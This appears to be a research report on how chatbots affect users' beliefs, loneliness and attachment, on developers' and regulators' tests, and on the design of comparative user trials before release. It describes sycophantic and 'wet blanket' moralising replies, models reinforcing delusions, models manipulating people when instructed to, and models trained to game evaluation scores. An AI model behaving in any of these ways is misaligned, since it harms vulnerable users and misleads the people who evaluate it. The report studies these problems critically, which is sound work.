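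Grok came last twice, but this is weaker evidence about the Grok family because both results came from Grok 4. They suggest that Grok 4 remained relatively unpersuasive when the researchers recruited new people and tested newer competing models. An earlier version, Grok-3, did not come last in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Testing Grok 4 twice was still useful, because it provides a link between the two experiments. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led it by 6.0 in November. If Grok 4 hadn't changed, Claude's improvement from one version to the next was:

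6.0 − 3.2 = 2.8 points

The 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 7.8, so Claude may not have improved. The comparison is also imperfect because in August the chatbots argued only against the wage rise, while in November they argued both for and against it.

### Keeping old models available

A repeat trial needs at least one model from the earlier trial, so researchers need access to versions that don't change. Developers already offer some dated versions through their APIs, which let Hackenburg and colleagues test GPT-4o from August 2024 alongside the March 2025 version. These versions are available only until the developer retires them. Business customers can also use older models in ChatGPT, but only for "a limited transition period", according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

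Anyone who has saved a Llama model's weights can run it years later, so researchers could repeat the Llama part of the trial by Bean and colleagues with the original model. To run an old Claude, GPT or Gemini model, they would need its developer to keep the weights and give them access.

Neither remedy preserves the whole product, which also includes hidden instructions, memory settings and filters, some of which companies don't publish. Researchers can at least check how closely the API's replies match the product's. Conlon and Schwardmann collected replies from ChatGPT itself and report that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as ChatGPT.

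### A trial that adds and drops models

Chen and colleagues call for "continuous benchmarking" to track how AI persuasion changes. One way would be to test the latest version from each developer every few months. Medical researchers use a similar design, called a *platform trial*, to add promising treatments and drop old ones without starting again.

Each round would need its own control group. If researchers compared a 2027 model with a control group from 2025, they could mistake a change in the public, such as greater familiarity with chatbots, for an effect of the model. A permanent control group wouldn't solve this, because people who avoided chatbots for years would become less and less like everyone else.

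Each round should also include one unchanged model, called an *anchor*, as Grok 4 was for Chen and colleagues. Suppose model A beats the anchor by 5 points in the first round and model B beats it by 3 points in the fourth. A's estimated lead over B is then 2 points, even though nobody tested them together.

Comparing models from different rounds through a shared anchor is less precise than comparing them directly in the same round. If each group's average has a standard error of 1.4 points, the gap between two models in the same round has a standard error of 2.0 points. Comparing through an anchor involves four groups instead of two, which raises the standard error of the gap to 2.8 points. The trial would need twice as many people per group to make up for this.

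The anchor's own effect could also change over time. People used to newer chatbots might find an old one clumsy, which would make every new model look better by comparison. Including two anchors would help, because if the gap between their effects changed, researchers would know that at least one was no longer reliable.

GPT-5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT, so a persuasion trial could finish while the models it tested were still in use. To do so, the researchers would have to prepare their analysis in advance and release results after each round. A loneliness trial would be harder to finish in time, because a four-week trial with thousands of people per model takes much longer to recruit for and run.

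### Studying behaviours instead of brands

Researchers could also study behaviours that new models are likely to share with old ones. If warmth makes people more attached to a chatbot, that finding could remain useful after the tested model is no longer available. But the same behaviour may affect people differently in another model, or once users have learned to take it into account.

Testing a finding on more than one version of a model gives some idea of whether it will last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%, so the finding wasn't limited to one version.

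Even broad findings can go out of date. In an earlier study with Claude 3.5, Chen and several co-authors found no significant difference in persuasion between AI and human campaigners. In the August 2025 experiment, all four newer models were more persuasive than the human advert.

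## Do developers and regulators already test effects on users before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic test how their models respond to distressed users, but they score the models' replies and don't measure the effects on people. Developers and public bodies have measured those effects in a few studies, mostly with models that had already been released. The best-known laws and codes don't require anyone to compare how rival chatbots affect their users.

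Developers report most of their tests in *system cards*, documents they publish alongside a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards.

### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better tests for conversations about mental and emotional distress. It updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. It published results from new tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October, 24 days after people had started using the updated model.

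One of these tests, Emotional Reliance, checks whether replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. Another language model does the grading. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards before and after the update:

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
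| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI said unwanted replies fell by 65% to 80% overall, depending on the subject. On the emotional reliance test, however, they fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%. OpenAI must have calculated the overall range differently or from other conversations, so the test score alone doesn't show how much ordinary conversations changed.

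Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The experts judged only the text of the replies and did not measure effects on users.

OpenAI has looked for signs of dependence among real users and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same share would be about 1.5 million people. The estimate can't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment.

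### Conversations with simulated users

OpenAI has since made its tests more realistic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user held long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The simulated user responded to what the model wrote, so a poor early reply could make the rest of the conversation worse. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on all three subjects.

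The score is the share of the model's replies that don't break OpenAI's rules. This can make problems look rarer than they are for users, who see many replies in a conversation. If 98% of replies were safe and mistakes occurred independently, about a third of 20-reply conversations would include at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. That helps it find and fix weaknesses, but it would make a comparison with other companies' models unfair. Suppose GPT and Claude each mishandle 5% of conversations, but not the same ones. A test that contained only the conversations GPT mishandled would make Claude look much better, even though the two are equally good overall. The tests give a new GPT model a similar advantage over the old ones.

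OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its own earlier models. It retested those models for the new card because its rules, graders and test questions change, and it warns against comparing the results with scores in older cards.

For users under 18, OpenAI tests the model with extra protections switched on. It trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of these tests, including emotional reliance, though it improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

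MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, covers more ordinary problems, such as a difficult relationship or everyday stress. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. OpenAI included it in two October system cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alongside the tests with simulated users. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can run it on rival models, but it too scores the models' replies rather than their effects on users.

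OpenAI's health tests have the same limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer answers tend to score higher without necessarily being more useful, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The deduction adjusts for length, but the medical trial by Bean and colleagues showed that good answers don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

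It can also be hard to tell which version a test covers. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month.

### Anthropic's tests of wellbeing and sycophancy

Anthropic includes user wellbeing in its standard safety tests and compares each new model with earlier Claude models. It found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests covering wellbeing and several other subjects. It reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5.

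Anthropic also tests for sycophancy and for what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to wet blanket replies. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase. A discouraging reply may benefit someone with a poor business plan, but it may also lead someone with a good one to give up on it.

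Some of Anthropic's fixes change its own product but not the underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems, and with some child safety problems, by updating the hidden instructions on claude.ai. People who use Claude through other companies' products could still encounter these problems.

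xAI's model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, also reported behavioural tests, including one for sycophancy.

### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI used to measure how its models changed people's opinions as part of its safety testing. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes a study of the model's voice mode with more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Conversations with the AI shifted opinions about 65% as much as conversations with a human did, and almost none of the effect remained a week later. The study did not compare GPT-4o with other developers' models.

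At that time, persuasion was one of the risks in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI removed it in April 2025 and said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its models for political campaigning and investigating misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the three remaining categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A new GPT model could therefore be far more persuasive than the last one without crossing any threshold in the framework. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance don't cover persuasion, because a model can discourage reliance and still change people's votes.

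Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Its *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with about 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. When the researchers told the model to manipulate participants, it changed their beliefs and behaviour.

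That study also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is direct evidence against relying on behavioural tests alone for manipulation. But the experiments covered only one model, so they can't show whether behavioural tests would rank rival models correctly.

Developers also try new versions on some of their users, but they may measure the wrong thing. Before releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

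### An independent comparison of 77 models

The most extensive comparison of how rival models behave with people in crisis comes from Transluce, a research organisation independent of the developers. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions and configurations of models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The 157 simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each model talked to each simulated user about four times.

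Automated judges scored 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, according to Transluce. Testing for these partly links behaviour to outcomes, which most behavioural tests don't do. The other half are more exploratory, such as helping with a story about suicide that may really be about the user.

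GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The three older models came from different developers but were within 13 percentage points of each other, a smaller gap than the 33 points between the best of them and the worst of the newest models. For this behaviour, a model's age seems to have mattered more than who made it. The newest models still differ widely, but the range doesn't show how much of the difference is between developers and how much is between models from the same developer.

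OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their APIs with the chatbots most people use. Apart from showing banners that point users to sources of help, the chatbots were not generally safer than the APIs. This finding covers the general pattern across models, so Anthropic's changes to the instructions on claude.ai may still have fixed the particular problems they targeted.

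Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the API, and the version in ChatGPT may have behaved differently. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic, but nobody measured whether any user got better or worse.

### What public bodies do

The UK AI Security Institute has helped run several of the largest trials of AI's effects on people, including Hackenburg and colleagues' work on persuasion and Kirk and colleagues' work on loneliness and attachment. These trials show that a public body can measure effects on thousands of users. But they were research projects that used already available models or altered versions of Llama, so no company was waiting for the results before releasing a model.

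In the US, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). It isn't known whether the government looks at effects on users. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

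Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and, at its request, first released them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI rated the models as high risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It didn't say whether officials had also asked about persuasion or emotional reliance. If officials wanted to measure loneliness, 30 days would barely cover a four-week trial, with no time to recruit people or analyse the results.

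The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering effects on users. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through persuasion or deception. It mentions studies with people as one method, but companies can choose others. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, which could in principle include harm to public health, but the code has no provision for measuring loneliness or comparing their models with competitors'.

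California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, deals with individual users more directly. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was human. They must also remind users known to be under 18, at least every three hours, to take a break.

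From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These figures will be hard to use for comparing chatbots. A chatbot could make more referrals because it harms more people, because it recognises distress better, or because more distressed people choose it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest AI developers and focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or cyberattacks. A slight increase in loneliness among millions of chatbot users wouldn't meet that definition.

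| Who | What they measure | In whom | When | Rival models compared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, system cards | Replies about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance | Simulated users and difficult test conversations | Around each release | No, only its own earlier models |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o voice study | Political opinions | More than 3,800 people | 2024 | No, compared with humans |
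| Anthropic, system cards | Replies on user wellbeing, and sycophancy | No people | Around each release | No, only earlier Claude models |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation study | Beliefs and behaviour | About 10,000 people | Published in 2026 | No, one model |
| Transluce | 14 behaviours in mental health conversations | 157 simulated users | Published in August 2026, after release | Yes, 77 versions and configurations |
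| UK AI Security Institute, with other researchers | Opinions, knowledge, attachment and wellbeing | Thousands of people | After release | In some trials |
| US voluntary framework | Not public | Not public | Up to 30 days before release | Not public |
| EU code of practice | Risk of harmful manipulation | The company chooses the method | Before release and afterwards | Not required |
| California's SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services | Users of companion chatbots | Every year from July 2027 | No |

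## What would a comparative user trial before release look like?

A developer could first spend days checking a new model's replies, then run trials with people that last up to a month, and keep monitoring users after release. A month-long trial comparing five models might need 20,000 people, and paying them could cost about $1.6 million. Nobody seems to have run the full sequence for a release, but researchers have already tried most of its parts.

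### Proposals for testing with people

After their medical trial, Bean and colleagues recommended that developers, policymakers and regulators use tests with real users as a basis for evaluating chatbots before deployment in healthcare. They suggested starting with invented cases, as they did, and moving to more realistic conditions once models do well on those. Hewitt and colleagues propose *DeliberationBench* for evaluation and ongoing monitoring of how models influence people's views.

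Both of those studies used single sessions. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that some harms build up over weeks or months, even when each reply would pass a safety test. It points out that the medical and car industries study how their products affect people during development and after sale.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a sequence in which developers of health products test the underlying model, then the product built on it, and then run a pilot or a staged rollout before releasing it widely. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) proposes introducing chatbots into psychiatry in stages that developers could reverse if something went wrong, an approach partly inspired by the way new treatments reach patients.

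A drug's chemical formula doesn't change, so a company can spend years testing the drug and then sell it for decades, while AI developers often replace a model within months. Chatbot trials have to be quicker than drug trials, and therefore less thorough, which makes monitoring after release more important.

### Four stages

The table sets out one possible design. The times are rough estimates and include recruiting people.

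| Stage | Time | What it measures | Result that would change the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural tests | Days | Replies to scripted and simulated users | More dangerous replies than the previous version's: fix the model before testing it on people |
| One-session trial | Weeks | Beliefs, and choices that have a right answer | More serious mistakes than with the previous version: delay release or block that use |
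| Four-week trial | Two to three months | Attachment and loneliness | An increase above a limit set in advance: change the model or product and test again |
| Monitoring | Months after release | Rare harms and slow changes | More harm among people given the new model: return them to the old one |

The first stage can take days. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers ran 1,680 trials in five days, giving 112 invented cases to each of 15 chatbots. They later tried to repeat the failed trials, but couldn't repeat six of them because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used.

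Simulated users need checking too. In the test described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), one model plays a person seeking mental health support and another grades the conversation. In an early version, the simulated users were unrealistically direct and open about their problems. The developers asked clinicians to rate some of the same conversations, to compare their ratings with the grading model's.

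A bad result at this stage can justify delaying a release, but a model that does well may still harm users, because Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did better than real ones. The results can also help researchers decide what to measure in the four-week trial. If the new model is much warmer than the old one, for example, the trial should include enough people to detect a small change in attachment.

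In the one-session trial, researchers would randomly assign people to the new model, the previous version or one of three rivals, without telling them which they had. Some would discuss a political issue with a model that had no instruction to persuade, and others with a model that did, since models can rank differently in the two conditions. A third group would use the model to make decisions that have right answers, such as those in the medical cases. If the new model were far more persuasive when instructed to persuade, the developer could still release its chatbot but restrict political campaigning by outside companies that use the model.

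The previous version is the most important comparison for the release decision, because many users would otherwise keep using it. Comparisons with rival models help show whether a problem is avoidable. If the new model makes people more attached but an equally useful rival doesn't, it is harder to argue that attachment is an unavoidable side effect of a good assistant.

The four-week trial should use the whole product, including its memory and hidden instructions. Fang and colleagues came close to this by giving participants ChatGPT accounts already set up for their assigned condition.

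After release, the developer could randomise the rollout and survey users of the old and new models at the same time. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls for companies to monitor mental health risks even for models they don't intend for clinical use. This matters because people also discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots.

### How many people would it take?

The four-week trial is the expensive part. The number of people needed for each model is approximately:

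*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference between two models, in standard deviations, that the trial should detect, and *r* is the correlation between people's scores at the start and the end. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d*.

If starting scores don't predict final ones (*r* = 0), detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per model, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,270, four times as many. The number needed is proportional to 1 − *r*², so with *r* = 0.7 it falls by about half, to 0.51 of those figures.

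The next table adds a 20% dropout rate and five models (the new one, the previous version and three rivals).

| Difference to detect | People per model, *r* = 0 | People per model, *r* = 0.7 | Recruits per model, with 20% dropout | Recruits for five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 390 | 200 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,270 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

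A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is very small for one person. On the eight-question loneliness scale that Fang and colleagues used, it equals about three in ten people moving one step on one question. Across a large population, it could still matter. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are severely lonely and everyone becomes 0.05 standard deviations lonelier. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the share who are severely lonely rises to about 10.9%, which adds about 900,000 people for every 100 million users.

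For loneliness, 0.7 may be a cautious estimate of the correlation between starting and ending scores. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, each extra point of loneliness at the start was associated with 0.88 extra points at the end. If scores varied about as much at the end as at the start, the correlation would be close to 0.88.

Attachment is harder to measure before the trial, because people can't be attached to a chatbot they haven't used. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after a week of use. In a comparison of models, that score could already reflect the model's effect. It would be safer to measure people's general tendency to become attached before they start, even if that predicts the final score less well.

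Dropout could also be much higher than 20%. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and ended up with 981, partly because they excluded people who skipped tasks or sent too few messages. At that rate, a trial would have to recruit about 8,300 people per model to finish with 3,200. Researchers comparing models should avoid such exclusions and try to survey everyone they assigned to a model.

Participants may also keep using their own chatbots. If only half of their use is with the assigned model, the measured difference between models might halve, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it. Researchers could reduce this problem by paying people to use only the assigned product and recording what else they use.

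*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. That changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.81 and increases the number of people needed by about 70%, from 20,000 to 34,000. The stricter threshold would be more than enough to correct for making four comparisons between the new model and the others.

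However, a strict threshold for detecting harm can make it easier to release a harmful model, because a small trial would rarely meet that threshold even if the model were harmful. The developer should instead be asked to show that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a set limit. If the two models are equally good, the same formula gives the number of people needed, with *d* as the limit and the original 1.96.

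For example, suppose the limit is an increase in loneliness of 0.05 standard deviations. With 3,200 people per model finishing the trial, the 95% interval would extend about 0.035 either side of the estimate. A model with an estimated increase of 0.01 would pass, because the interval ends at 0.045. A model with an estimated increase of 0.03 would not pass, because the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.065, so the increase isn't statistically significant but could still be above the limit. In that case, the developer could release the model to a small random group and keep measuring.

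Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who completed their study. At that rate, paying 16,000 people to finish a trial of five models would cost $1.6 million, plus recruitment, staff and running the models. A trial designed to detect differences of 0.10 would cost $400,000 in payments.

One-session trials are far cheaper. When about 43% of people choose correctly, as in the trial by Bean and colleagues, a gap of 5 percentage points between two models is about 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting it takes roughly 1,570 answers per model, or 785 people giving two answers each. At the £2.25 per person that Bean and colleagues paid, testing five models would cost about £9,000. That is cheap enough to repeat the trial with new people before acting on a surprising result.

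### Could trials keep up with releases?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI systems change faster than traditional experiments can run, and a four-week trial wouldn't fit into the US framework's 30-day window.

One-session trials are more practical. Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment about three months after their first, and a team that already had volunteers and software could move faster. Ibrahim and colleagues call for shared tools and protocols for such studies, and note that most platforms support only single sessions.

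A developer could start the four-week trial while it finished its other tests, but the model might change again before release. The developer could then repeat the behavioural tests on the final version and, if they showed a noticeable change, repeat the trial with people. This compromise would miss changes that the behavioural tests don't detect.

Requiring a two-month trial before every release could also harm people by keeping them on a worse model for longer. In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions much less often than older ones did. Urgent safety fixes should therefore be able to skip the later stages, with monitoring afterwards. The four-week trial makes most sense for changes likely to affect users' relationships with the model, such as a new voice, longer memory or a warmer manner.

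### Rare harms and vulnerable people

An average can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a model makes one user in a hundred lonelier by one standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 80,000 people per model even with *r* = 0.7. If researchers could identify a group in which one person in five was affected, the average effect in that group would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 200 people per model would be enough.

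It isn't yet clear how to identify such a group. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and that people who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. These findings are exploratory, but they suggest whom to recruit in larger numbers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly criticises behavioural tests because they usually don't account for who the user is, even though the same reply may be safe for one person and dangerous for another.

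Some harms are too rare for any trial of this kind to detect. If one user in 10,000 has a severe crisis each month with the old model, and the new model doubles that rate, a month-long trial would need about 235,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A company with 100 million users could reach that number by giving the new model to fewer than one in 400 of them, but it would also need a reliable way to count crises.

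Researchers also have to look for harm deliberately. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that many trials still rely on user satisfaction or symptom improvement and don't systematically track possible harms.

### Is it ethical to expose people to the risk?

A trial of harmful effects may harm its participants. Bean and colleagues limited this risk by using invented medical cases, but their participants didn't feel the fear of someone with real symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users for some research on young people and people with mental health problems, but warn that simulations can misrepresent these groups.

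People will use the model after release whether or not there is a trial. In an interview with Frances (2026), the software testing specialists Monperrus and Stenqvist call it "unconscionable to treat the public like experimental guinea pigs" by waiting until users are harmed before looking for dangers. Trial participants at least give consent, and researchers can watch over them. Fang and colleagues, for example, had ethics board approval, monitored the study for extreme use and included details of mental health support with every survey.

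This argument doesn't justify every trial. It would be wrong to give suicidal people a model that had done badly in simulated conversations about suicide. Researchers could begin with people at low risk, set rules in advance for stopping the trial, and include more vulnerable people only if the early results were reassuring. Until they had tested the model with more vulnerable people, they couldn't claim it was safe for them.

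### Training to the test

Once a score affects a release, developers have a reason to train for it. A model could learn to avoid phrases that a sycophancy test penalises while still presenting only the facts that support the user. Hewitt and colleagues warn against using *DeliberationBench* as a training target.

Outcomes measured in people are harder to manipulate, but they can still be manipulated. A chatbot that often told users how independent they were might lower their scores on a dependence questionnaire without making them less dependent. To reduce this risk, researchers could also measure behaviour, such as how often people saw their friends, and keep some questions and topics secret until the trial ended.

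Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments have linked a behaviour to an effect on people, researchers can use a cheap test of that behaviour instead of repeating the experiments. The savings would be large, but developers could train their models to do well on these tests. Researchers would need to check from time to time, with new models and new people, that the link still held.

### Which changes in belief are good?

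A trial can measure whether people's beliefs about factual questions became more accurate, but this is much harder for policy opinions. If a new model makes its users more supportive of a carbon tax, some people will see that as progress and others as propaganda.

*DeliberationBench* offers a way round this, but only for people who accept deliberative polls as a good process. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose the briefing materials, that the idea comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data are American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll.

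A difference from the poll should therefore lead to an investigation, not automatically block a release. Researchers could read the conversations to find out whether the model supplied a useful fact, left out one side or made something up. Hewitt and colleagues suggest paying especially close attention to shifts that benefit the model's developer. For example, if talking to a chatbot made people less supportive of rules for chatbots, its developer should have to explain why.

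### Better than a rival but still harmful

A new model can be less harmful than a competing model and still harm its users. For example, it might make people 0.08 standard deviations lonelier than they would be without AI, while the competing model makes them 0.12 standard deviations lonelier.

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that an effect always depends on what would have happened otherwise. Drug trials often compare a new treatment with the existing one, because that is what patients would normally get. For a chatbot, the alternative might be an older model, a web search, a friend or nothing at all. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation that leads people to make decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but according to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specifies which alternative to compare against.

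The trial could therefore include a sixth group that carries on without an assigned chatbot, which would add another 4,000 recruits. This group needs careful handling. Tappin describes a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in which the control group was on a waiting list to use it. Critics pointed out that knowing they had to wait may have made those people feel worse, and so made Therabot look better. Many people in a usual-habits group would use chatbots anyway, so the trial would measure the effect of adding the new model, not the effect of AI as a whole.

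### Who should run the trials?

Only the developer has the model before release, and it also has the money and users needed for a trial, but it has an obvious interest in a good result. One example of sharing the work is the study by Fang and colleagues, which researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran together. OpenAI removed personal information from the conversations before passing them to the MIT team, which protected participants but also meant that the company handled the data first.

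In a consultation response on AI-enabled medical devices, published by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), researchers recommend a trusted outside evaluator for mental health chatbots. They also want developers to give researchers API access to the same models that users get. Both ideas would suit trials of general-purpose chatbots. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign participants, collect the survey answers and publish the results whether or not they were favourable.

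The body should publish its plan and its limits before collecting data, so that nobody can change the limits later. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that outsiders check the data and repeat the analysis. It cites research in the social and behavioural sciences in which only 34% of reanalyses closely matched the original estimates, although 74% reached the same broad conclusion. A model that barely passed might therefore fail under another reasonable analysis.

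The conversations are the most sensitive data, since people may describe an illness or a failing marriage. The independent body could store them separately from names and payment details and let approved researchers analyse them on its own computers without taking copies. Developers would get the overall results and enough detail to fix problems, but not users' conversations with rival developers' models.
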